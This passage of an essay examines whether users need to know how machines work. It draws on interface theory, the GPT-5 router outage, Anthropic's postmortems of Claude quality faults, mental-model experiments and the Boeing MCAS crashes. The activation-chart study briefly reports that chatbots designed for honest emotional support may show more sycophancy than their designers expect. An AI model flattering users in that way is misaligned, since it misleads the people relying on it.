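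Dourish supported his proposal with examples like these and reported no trials with users. He acknowledged that deciding what is inherent takes judgement, usually based on the known failings of existing designs. A designer who has never thought about a server's disk filling up may omit the disk from the account. For photocopiers, Dourish suggested starting from what people already believe about how copying works, because an account is useless if anyone can see from the paper's path that it is wrong.

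### Alienation

In *The Experience of Computation*, Dourish (2002) later criticized designers more broadly for presenting computers through familiar things such as folders and desktops. This helps people on their first day, but a folder on the screen may stand for a floppy disk, part of the hard disk, a digital camera or a server hundreds of miles away. These differ in speed and in how they fail, and the shared icon makes it harder for users to learn why the computer responds as it does. Dourish called this alienation because the design deliberately distances users from the technology that acts on their behalf.

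He added that even people with no interest in computers form beliefs about what causes what. If that is right, users who can't see the workings will still form a mental model of the system, but probably a less accurate one. An interface designer who says that users don't need to know how the system works therefore still shapes what they believe about it, even if unintentionally.

Dourish used driving as a comparison. Few drivers study the physics of engines, but most can hear an engine straining and know to change gear. The noise helps them even though they have only a very rough idea of how the engine works.

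Providing something like engine noise on purpose is difficult. Dourish and Johan Byttner built VaVoom, a system that displays the activity of a running Java program. Programmers responded well in informal use, but Dourish considered the displays much too low-level for ordinary users. His claim that alienation harms understanding over time is plausible, but he offered no measurements of this effect.

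### Delays and failures are outputs too

Defenders of the black box can reply that Dourish was criticizing an incomplete description, which should have included delays, error messages and half-filled progress bars because they are outputs too. Dourish himself noted that any aspect of a system that reveals information is part of its interface.

This reply saves premise 1, which says that a person deals with a machine only through its inputs and outputs. The user can observe, now or later, the effects of everything that goes wrong in Dourish's examples. But the relation between inputs and outputs must then cover much more. For the file copy, it must include how long the copy takes on a busy network, what the progress bar does if the cable is unplugged, and what is on the server afterwards. Two programs that match on commands and results may differ on all of these, so a replacement part that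 fits the official description may still give the user a different interaction. Premise 4 also becomes harder to satisfy, because it requires a judge to know this larger relation well enough.

The reply gives little help to the user with the failed copy. She already has the outputs (a bar at 40% and an error message) but lacks a way to interpret them. Dourish made the same point about the sound of an engine, which is useful only to someone with at least a simple idea of how a car works.

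Defenders could offer her a rule such as "open the file on the server before deleting the original". This would protect her against both failures in the table. But it covers only one kind of mishap, like the rule about saving before removing the floppy disk. She still wouldn't know why the copy is slow or whether to wait for it. A rough picture of data waiting at several points along the way would help her with those questions too.

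### How much does the user need to know?

Dourish left it to designers to decide what an account should include. Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel developed a formal test in 2002 for whether a user's simplified model of a machine is adequate, and applied it to the autopilot of a commercial aircraft. The designer needs to write down the machine's states and how events change them, the states and changes in the user's model, and the differences between states that matter for the user's task. The test then runs the machine and the user's model side by side through every possible sequence of events and looks for these problems:

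- In an error state, the user's model has the machine in one mode when it is really in another, and the difference matters for the task.
- In a blocking state, the machine can respond to an event in a way that the user's model leaves out.
- In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a response that the machine won't make.

The model is adequate if none of these ever occurs.

Take an electric heater with a lamp, a power button and a timer button. In Steady mode it heats until someone turns it off, and in Timed mode it turns itself off after an hour. The lamp looks the same in both modes.

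| Mode | Lamp | After power button | After timer button | After an hour untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | dark | Steady | Off | Off |
| Steady | lit | Off | Timed | Steady |
| Timed | lit | Off | Steady | Off |

Suppose a gardener uses this heater to keep seedlings warm, so she cares whether it is heating. In her model, the heater is either on or off, and the power button switches between the two. She doesn't know about the timer button. When she turns the heater on, she enters a blocking state, because the timer button would now do something that her model leaves out. If she knocks that button by accident, the heater goes into Timed mode while her model stays at "on". An hour later the heater is off but her model is still at "on", which is an error state. If she then presses the power button to turn the heater off without first looking at the lamp, she will turn it on.

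Her neighbour has a more expensive heater, whose timer button also works when the heater is off. If he expects the same from this one, he is in an augmenting state before he touches it, and when he presses the timer button, the heater will stay cold.

A user who knows all three modes has an adequate model and can keep track of the heater from the moment she turns it on. But if she walks into a room where somebody else has left the lamp lit, she can't tell Steady from Timed. Dix and Runciman described this problem with their cup of tea. Pressing the timer button won't help, since the lamp stays lit either way. She can press the power button twice, which leaves the heater in Steady whichever mode it was in before. Alternatively, the maker could add a second lamp.

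In 2007 Heymann and Degani published a method for deriving the smallest adequate models from the description of the machine. Suppose the heater has two heating elements, A and B, and swaps between them every ten minutes to spread the wear. It has five internal states: Off, Steady-A, Steady-B, Timed-A and Timed-B. The method starts with only the differences that matter for the task, so Off forms one group and the four heating states form another. After an hour untouched, the heater switches off if it was in a Timed state but not if it was in a Steady one, so the heating group has to be split in two. After that, every event takes the A and B versions of a state to the same group, and the splitting stops. The gardener needs only three modes, Off, Steady and Timed, and can ignore which element is on.

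This resembles the splitting used to compare Moore's machines, but it starts from what the user cares about instead of the machine's outputs. The full method also handles machines in which some events can't happen in some states. Such machines may have more than one model that can't be reduced further.

The test's result depends on how the designer describes the machine. If element B burns out, Steady-B no longer heats, and the difference between A and B matters from the start. The three-mode model was adequate for a working heater but fails for a broken one, and the test can reveal this only if the designer has included the fault. The test also assumes that people follow their models without slips, which only experiments can check.

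### One name for several models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users saw one name for several AI models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's technical documentation listed a main model, a smaller one for speed, and "thinking" versions for deeper reasoning. A program called a router chose between them for each question. Until then, users had picked a model from a list that was hard to decipher, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as the solution. Hiding the models was meant to give users less to learn, which is the usual reason for abstraction.

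Soon after the launch, part of the router failed. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Altman wrote that the automatic switcher had been down for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised to change how the router made its choices.

A user could see that an answer was poor that day, but could not easily tell why. The question might have been too hard for any of the models, the router might have classified it as easy and sent it to a fast one, or the router might have stopped working. A long pause before the answer would have suggested a thinking model to a user who knew that such models take longer, but a quick answer could have come from either a working router or a broken one.

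OpenAI had disclosed that the router existed, but press reports differed on which models the name covered. VentureBeat described regular, mini, nano and pro versions with an optional thinking mode, which does not match the list Fortune took from OpenAI's documentation. Even a correct list would not have told users which model had answered them.

By Degani and Heymann's standard, what users needed to know depends on what they were doing. Someone asking for a pancake recipe would probably do the same thing whichever model answered. Someone checking a contract might want to ask again with a thinking model if a non-thinking one had answered, so a mental model with the single state "GPT-5" is inadequate for her. She does not need to know whether the router was broken, because she would ask again in either case. A reviewer deciding how good GPT-5 is would need to know that, since a day with a broken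 router is poor evidence of how the system normally performs.

Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Altman also promised an easier way to turn on thinking manually. A label helps only users who know what the model names mean, but together with the manual control it comes close to the two-way connection Dourish wanted, because users can see which model is answering and change it.

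### Faults that nobody announced

In the same month, users of Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, began complaining of worse answers. They were right, but this time the cause was a set of faults that the company did not yet know about. Anthropic explained the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

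A separate fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. Another came from a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and could make the system ignore the most likely next word. This fault came and went with apparently unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, so the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

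A user can tell that Thai in the middle of an English sentence is a malfunction without knowing how language models work. The misrouted requests were much harder to recognise, because their answers were just worse. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. If the system had routed each request independently, with 0.8% going wrong, the chance of two misrouted requests in a row would have been about 1 in 15,600. With sticky routing, one user could get a run of bad answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. If they didn't know about the routing, each had reason to doubt what the other reported.

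Users also couldn't tell whether worse answers came from a fault or from a decision by the company to save money, because the two would look much the same from outside. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and users had to take the company's word for it.

Anthropic's engineers could look inside the system, but this was of limited use until they knew where to look, and they took weeks to find the causes. Their tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations. Reports from users helped them narrow down the faults. According to *Model output quality* (2025), a page of Anthropic's service notices, the company announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the routing fault began.

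Degani and Heymann's test would not have caught these faults either, because it works from a description of the machine and no description included them. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on all of them. As long as it succeeds, users can ignore the hardware, as the gardener ignores elements A and B. But the stray characters and the compiler fault came from only one of the three, so for a while the hardware affected the answers.

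### A session left for more than an hour

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product. The models had not changed, so users may learn little about the system they are using from the model's name. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that users' symptoms varied greatly with when they used the tool and which features they relied on.

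Anthropic had explained one of the changes to users in a message inside the tool. On 4 March it lowered the default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. Users could change the setting back. Many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. Some may have been content with medium, while others may not have connected the setting with the answers they were getting. Showing users the setting that affected their answers did not ensure that they would change it.

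On 16 April Anthropic added a hidden instruction limiting the length of Claude's replies, and removed it four days later. In the company's later tests, the instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. A programmer might have noticed the shorter replies, but would have struggled to detect a decline of that size in a few days of ordinary work.

The remaining change, made on 26 March, closely matches the problem of the user who goes away for a cup of tea. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made its previous edits. To save users money, Anthropic meant to discard old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but a programming error made the tool keep discarding it at every later turn. Two sessions could therefore show the same conversation even though one had kept its earlier reasoning and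 the other was losing more of it with each message.

People who came back to such a session found that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and sometimes chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the same error also explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly, since it stopped the system from reusing stored text. A user might have noticed both problems without suspecting that a long break had caused them. The error lasted only as long as the program kept running, so restarting Claude Code would probably have stopped it, but would not have restored the reasoning already lost.

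## Experiments on whether knowing the workings helps

A Claude Code user who knew that a long break could make the tool lose its earlier reasoning might have restarted it instead of arguing with it. Examples like this are easy to find after something has gone wrong, but counterexamples are easy to find too. Nearly everyone can make a telephone call, and hardly anyone knows how the network connects it. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tested whether such knowledge helps. They teach some people how a machine works and others only how to operate it, then compare how well they do.

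### Memorised steps and mental models

People who learn how a machine works acquire a mental model of it, which they can use to predict what it will do. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a research review, says users can "run" such a model, trying out an action in their heads before deciding whether to do it. They can't do this with a memorised list of steps. For example, many users of the Michigan Terminal System printed a file by typing two long lines of near-nonsense, changing only the file name each time. This worked for printing, but would have been little help to someone who wanted to do something slightly different.

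A mental model need not match what is inside the machine. The review calls a model a "surrogate" if it gives all the right outputs without describing how the machine produces them. Someone with a surrogate could predict everything a calculator does without being able to explain any of it. The psychologist Richard Young pointed out that a good surrogate is very hard to build, even for a pocket calculator.

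People also build models without being taught, often bad ones. Mayer and Bayman (1981), in *Psychology of calculator languages*, compared what novices and experts think goes on inside a four-function calculator. Even experienced users disagreed about when it does the arithmetic. Some thought it did so as soon as they pressed a number key, others when they pressed a key such as plus, and others only when they pressed equals. An experiment therefore compares people who were taught a model with people who came up with their own, not with people who have none.

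### A calculator with a hidden stack

In the early 1980s, Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran taught students to use a calculator that keeps its numbers in a stack. On a typical calculator of this kind, each new number goes on top of a pile. An arithmetic key takes the top two numbers off the pile and puts the result back. The display shows only the top number, so the rest of the pile is hidden state. To work out (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), a user would press these keys:

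| Keys | Display | Waiting underneath |
|---|---|---|
| 3, ENTER, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| + | 7 | nothing |
| 5, ENTER, 6 | 6 | 5, then 7 |
| + | 11 | 7 |
| × | 77 | nothing |

A student can memorize this sequence and get the right answer every time. But suppose she has just added 2 and 3 and now wants to divide 20 by the result. If she types 20 and presses the division key, the calculator will show 0.25, because it divides the lower number in the pile, 5, by the upper one, 20. A student who pictures the pile can predict this and enter the 20 before adding 2 and 3.

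Halasz and Moran gave one group of students step-by-step instructions for standard calculations, and gave another group instructions that also described the stack and the other internal stores. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, but the second group did better on new ones.

Christine Borgman found much the same with library searches in the 1980s. In *The User's Mental Model of an Information Retrieval System* (Borgman 1999), students with little or no experience of computers used a system that combined search terms with logical operators such as AND and OR. Those who learned a conceptual model of the system did better on complex searches than those who learned procedures, but the two groups did not differ on simple searches.

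These results fit the black-box view for routine work. Customers do almost nothing but routine work at a cash machine, so teaching them about the note feeder probably wouldn't help them. The results also fit the floppy disk example, where knowing about the two copies of the text helped most when the user had no rule to follow.

Like a set of rules, a model may not cover every task. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes an experiment by Schlager and Ogden, who taught people to search a database using either a model or a method. Both sped up learning for the queries they covered. Whichever they had been taught, people made errors when a query did not fit what they had learned.

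### The phaser bank

Kieras and Bovair (1983) ran one of the most detailed of these early experiments, reported in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. They built a small control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four lights. The goal was always to make one particular light flash. Half of the 40 people whose results they used learned ten procedures for the panel by rote, and the other half learned the same procedures after studying a description of what was inside.

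The description came from *Star Trek*. The panel supposedly controlled a weapon called a phaser bank. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, one main and one secondary, and the selector determined which one fed the phasers. Lights showed whether the booster and the main accumulator were working, but the secondary accumulator had no light. People in this group had to answer every quiz question correctly before going on to the procedures.

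Two of the procedures were for normal operation and eight were for malfunctions. In some malfunctions, switching to the other accumulator made the light flash. In others nothing did, and the user had to report an error and shut down. Kieras and Bovair tested everyone immediately after training, again after asking them to find shortcuts, and once more about a week later.

| | Learned the description | Rote only |
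|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures over all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The benefit of learning the description was clearest in the shortcuts people took. When the booster failed, the taught procedure was to turn on the power, set the selector, press the firing button, see that nothing happened, and then report an error. But the booster's light stayed off from the moment the power came on, so someone who knew that all the power went through the booster could report the error without using the selector or the button. After a week, people who had learned the description did this 72% of the time when using the main accumulator, compared with 32%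 for the rote group.

The description took an average of 1,141 seconds (about 19 minutes) to learn and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so training would have been faster without it. At 76 seconds saved per procedure, it would have taken about fifteen procedures to make up the time spent learning the description. But about four-fifths of the saving came from just three procedures. One was the first that anybody learned. The other two were the first in which an accumulator failed and the user had to switch to the other one, a step that must look arbitrary to someone who has never heard of accumulators.

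Knowing the description sometimes made things worse. In 28% of their 174 errors, people who had learned it gave up without pressing a firing button because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. The same mistake made up only 5% of the rote group's 300 errors. Both groups did very badly when the phaser bank was broken. The main accumulator's light was on, so there was no point in trying the secondary one, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. They seem to have made up a simple rule to try both accumulators before giving up.

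Kieras and Bovair then asked ten other people to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the description all started with the main accumulator, a route that takes at least 7 actions, and averaged 7.4 actions to make the light flash. Four of the five who didn't know it started with the shorter route through the secondary accumulator, which needs 5 actions, but they took an average of 26 actions to find it. They often pressed buttons that the selector had disconnected, or pressed them with the power off. On the first round of malfunctions, people without the description averaged 23.1 actions and those with it averaged 9.2. By the last round, the averages were 8.2 and 8.4.

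So people without the description caught up by trial and error. On a laboratory control panel, this only took extra time. Trial and error would be a worse way to learn about a machine where a wrong action can't be undone, such as Ashby's enemy mine.

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* later reported that the models in Kieras and Bovair's work gave no benefit over rote learning, but the figures in Kieras and Bovair's report contradict this.

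### Which facts helped

The description might have helped because of any of the several kinds of information it contained, or because it made the task more fun. Kieras (1984) separated these possibilities in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model for a Simple Device*, using results from 30 people who had to work out how to operate the same sort of panel in ten situations. Only some of them learned how each control connected to the components and to the flow of power. Some of those who learned this and some of those who didn't were given the *Star Trek* story. The table gives the average number of actions people tried in each situation.

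| | *Star Trek* story | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Knew how the controls connected | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Did not know | 17.7 | 24.3 |

People who got only the story read that matter and antimatter supplied the phasers' energy, that dilithium crystals controlled the reaction, and that the energy was stored in rings circulating inside a doughnut-shaped vessel. This described the mechanism but didn't tell them which way to turn the selector. They did a little better than people who had read nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only five people in each of these two groups, Kieras could easily have missed a modest benefit, but he was very unlikely to miss one as large as the benefit of knowing the connections.

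Kieras also wrote a computer program that contained the diagram and some general rules about routing power along a path. The program could work out the procedures from these alone. This doesn't prove that people reason the same way, although the program also predicted fairly well where they would pause between actions.

A laboratory computer read the panel's switches and turned its lights on and off. The panel had no booster, accumulators or phasers, so everyone who benefited from learning "how the device works" had learned something false about what was inside it.

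A defender of the black-box view can argue that the diagram helped because it summarised the panel's behaviour in a form that people could remember and reason with. Ten procedures of up to nine steps each are hard to keep in mind, but it is easy to follow power along a line through a few boxes. Dix's monotone closure also summarises behaviour, and it makes no claim about internal parts. By this argument, users need a good surrogate, and the real mechanism is only one possible source.

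The argument works for everything the computer had been programmed to simulate. If the computer itself had crashed, people using the diagram would have looked for a fault in a booster that did not exist. A false mechanism can be good enough for the cases its designer anticipated, but there is no reason to expect it to be right about others. The unanticipated cases are the ones in which Halasz and Moran found that a model helps.

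### Apartment prices

A person at the control panel only has to predict what the panel will do, because a flashing light shows when they have succeeded. With a machine that gives advice, the user must also decide whether the advice is right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues studied both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people.

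The machine was a formula that estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. It multiplied features of an apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed amounts and added the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the whole formula, and others saw only its estimate. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded estimates, with one exception near the end, so nearly all the differences between the groups came from how much of the formula they could see.

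The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom got no help from a formula. The others practised on ten apartments and then looked at twelve more. For each of those twelve, they guessed the formula's estimate of the price, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own estimate.

People who could see the short formula were clearly the best at predicting its estimates, which agrees with the control panel results. But they followed its estimates no more closely than people who used the long formula without seeing it followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, participants with a formula did better than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying its estimates.

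The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the formula's mistakes. Both versions of the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One apartment was made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the formula could see why, yet they corrected the estimate less than those who saw only the number. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Here too, participants who could see the formula gave worse estimates, and those who had no formula at all did best.

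Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were much the same. People who could see the long formula had more trouble than the other groups guessing its output, and their own price estimates for ordinary apartments were the least accurate.

A third experiment changed the order of events. It had 1,000 new participants, who estimated all twelve prices before they heard that there was a formula. The researchers could then measure how far each person moved towards its advice:

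weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |formula's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees an estimate of $1.2 million and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way, which gives a weight of 0.25. The average weight was about the same whether people saw the short formula or had the long one hidden. But people who could see a formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments did. They had already looked at the apartments on their own, so they may have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms before the formula took up their attention.

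In the last experiment, some participants saw an extra message when an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who could see the formula corrected it less than those who couldn't, as in the earlier results. The message almost eliminated this difference, which supports the idea that the formula distracted people from the apartment.

These results come from people who had just been introduced to the formula and had little at stake. An estate agent who had used it for a year might well have learned to distrust how it handled bathrooms. The participants had also learned much less about the formula than Kieras and Bovair's participants had about their control panel. Before starting, they read a short description and answered one question about how many features the formula used, whereas Kieras and Bovair's participants studied for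 19 minutes and had to pass a full quiz.

The experiments are also relevant to the idea that a person deals with a machine only through its inputs and outputs. The formula gave everyone the same estimates, but displaying it added another output, so users had to divide their attention among the formula, the estimate and the description of the apartment. Showing users the mechanism therefore changes the interaction and can make it worse.

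### Explanations across many experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied one simple formula. A 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. When the person alone did better than the AI system alone, the two together tended to do better than either.

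In many of the experiments, people received an explanation of the AI's output, but on average this made no significant difference to how well the person and the AI did together. That average includes both good and bad explanations, and many of them may not have described the mechanism accurately. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that adding an explanation will generally help people decide when to follow a machine. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so most of the AI systems in them were far weaker than those in use now, and many did only one thing.

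### Showing people a chatbot's activations

A language model can't display its formula as the apartment program did, because the formula contains billions of numbers. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tried showing people a small summary instead. Users designed a chatbot by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its character. Before talking to the chatbot, they could see a prediction of its personality based on what was happening inside the model.

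As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Karny and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers for each of eight traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For empathy, they told a small open model, Llama 3.2, either to respond with compassion or to be detached and stick to the facts. They gave it 40 situations, such as a friend who had just lost a job. They then subtracted the average activations for the detached answers from the average for the compassionate ones. The result is a list of numbers b that points from detachment towards empathy.

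To score a new system prompt, they took the activations at its last word or part of a word, a, and calculated how far these went in that direction:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. After rescaling, the scores appeared in a circular chart, where stronger traits stuck out further.

The scores were better for some traits than for others. Karny and colleagues checked them using prompts another AI model had written to express each trait at one of five levels. The intended level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This check did not compare the scores with how the chatbot then behaved.

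In the main study, 80 people each designed a chatbot to give emotional support. They first rated how strongly they expected it to show each trait. Then 42 saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to talk to the chatbot and could revise the prompt.

People's ratings before they saw any chart differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse (counting opposites such as "honest" and "sycophantic" separately). People expected their chatbots to be more honest and encouraging, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. The researchers acknowledged that some of this gap may come from how they converted the ratings to the same scale as the scores. But if the scores are roughly right, people who write a prompt for a kind and honest companion may get more flattery than they expect.

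The chart did not noticeably change what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their chatbots had similar scores. They also felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. It is unknown whether they actually became better at predicting it, because Karny and colleagues tested people's predictions only before they saw the chart. With about 40 people in each group, the study could also have missed moderate effects.

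People who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot, at 5.60 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.13, but the difference may not be due to the chart. They had already reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the increase over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference between 5.60 and 5.13 was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach the usual level of statistical significance, and with that many comparisons one may well do so by chance.

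If the chart did raise trust, that would not necessarily be good, because a chart that raises trust equally in reliable and unreliable chatbots makes it harder for users to tell them apart. Participants rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, so asking users whether a view of the internals is helpful is evidently a poor way to learn whether it changes what they do.

One participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, commented that the chart showed the chatbot was not prioritizing either, and that the chatbot then gave false information. The chart might be useful because it gave this user a reason for suspicion before the conversation began, but a single case can't show that it predicts false answers.

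Another participant found that changing the prompt altered the character far more than expected, and that small adjustments were difficult. Kieras's results suggest why. His successful groups knew what each switch did to the flow of power. Like the lights on his control panel, and unlike his diagram, the chart showed the chatbot's state but not which words in the prompt had produced it. Karny and colleagues suggested highlighting the words that had influenced each score, which would supply some of the missing connections.

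### Predicting a machine and catching its mistakes

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that people can't have calibrated trust in an AI system without an accurate enough mental model of it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand. The model need only be functional, covering what the system can do, when it is likely to succeed and how it fails. They propose teaching this in schools, partly by having pupils build and modify simple systems.

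The apartment experiments show that knowing how a machine calculates is not enough to catch its mistakes. People who saw the short formula could predict its estimates well, but to notice the error they also had to know that a third bathroom adds little to an apartment with one bedroom. They could not learn this from the formula, which overvalued the third bathroom. They had to combine what they knew about apartments with what they knew about the formula while busy with something else.

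A control panel makes no claims about the world, so its users need no outside knowledge. The panel Kieras and Bovair used also had a small mechanism, and they gave people time to learn it thoroughly. The long apartment formula had only eight features, yet people who could see it struggled to predict its estimates. No one could hold the workings of a language model in mind, so its users will always depend on someone else to choose which parts to show them. Kieras's story about energy rings shows that a vivid account of a machine's workings can leave out everything the user needs.

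The message about unusual apartments improved people's judgement more than seeing the formula did, although it did not explain how the formula worked. This supports the black-box view of what users need to know. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen those apartments because they could see that the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. Knowing the formula helped the researchers work out where to look for a mistake, even though showing it to participants made the mistake harder for them to catch.

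## Judging people who used a machine they could not see into

In the apartment experiments, people who missed the formula's mistakes lost nothing. In October 2018 and March 2019, the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft could not stop software from pushing the nose down, and 346 people died. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed shortfalls in their accounts. In both cases, someone had to decide how much the users were to blame, and the obvious evidence, the machine's output and what the user did next, was badly misleading.

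### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

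*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it. MCAS operated only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down, for about ten seconds on the accident flights. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the angle still appeared too high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

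The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, reviewed the design after the crashes and listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second (FAA, 2022).

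The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 for permission to leave it out, and the FAA agreed. Including it might have meant more training, which airlines would have had to pay for. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft has a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS" and another on an indicator light that Boeing decided against.

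### A fault that pilots supposedly knew how to handle

Boeing also had a technical reason to think pilots didn't need this knowledge. Pilots already trained for a runaway stabilizer, a fault in which the stabilizer moves when nobody has commanded it. The signs are a turning trim wheel beside the pilots' seats, a dropping nose and a heavier control column. Pilots respond by holding the column firmly, turning off the autopilot, setting two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor, and trimming by hand. This procedure works whatever caused the movement, so if a false MCAS activation gave the same signs, pilots could stop it without having heard of MCAS.

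This is the black-box argument applied to a cockpit. A pilot can treat two faults as one if they look the same and respond to the same switches. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and act at once, as FAA guidance allowed. It therefore classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The classification determined how strictly the design had to guard against the fault, and Indonesian investigators later found that it had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable.

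Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. It moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, but did not simulate a faulty sensor, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the software could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing had pilots assess the change in a simulator and kept the classification.

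In a real aircraft, the cause mattered because the stall warning also depended on the angle of attack, and the computers used the angle to correct the airspeed and altitude readings. A sensor that read too high therefore set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. Pilots in the air would face several problems at once, rather than the one presented in the simulator, and the alerts pointed to different checklists.

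Alarms are outputs, so a defender of the black-box view can fairly reply that Boeing tested the wrong outputs. Premise 2 still holds, because a false MCAS activation looked different to the pilots from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. Boeing's mistake concerned premise 4, because it relied on a relation between faults and cockpit effects that it did not know well enough. Anyone who had traced the sensor's signal through the aircraft could have listed the alarms that Boeing's tests left out, without waiting for a sensor to fail.

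### What the crews faced

The NTSB used preliminary accident reports to compare Boeing's assumptions with what happened on three flights. The first two were consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft with different crews.

| | Left sensor too high by | Other warnings | What the pilots did about the stabilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's simulator test | not simulated | none | expected to recognise the fault and act at once |
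| Lion Air, flight before the accident | about 20° | stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | used the cutout switches after several activations, and landed |
| Lion Air 610 | about 20° | the same | trimmed against more than 20 activations, without using the cutout switches |
| Ethiopian 302 | about 59° | the same, and a master caution | used the cutout switches after two activations, then apparently reconnected the motor |

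A runaway stabilizer normally keeps moving. MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it and stayed inactive for five seconds, so each time they could think they had solved the problem. In earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also interrupted an automatic nose-down movement, but Boeing had to bypass that interruption for MCAS to work. Pilots who relied on their experience of older 737s would therefore have expected pulling back to stop the movement, when it no longer did.

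On the flight before the accident, the captain set the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He set them to cutout again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He learned from this sound black-box experiment which switches to use, but not what was wrong with the aircraft.

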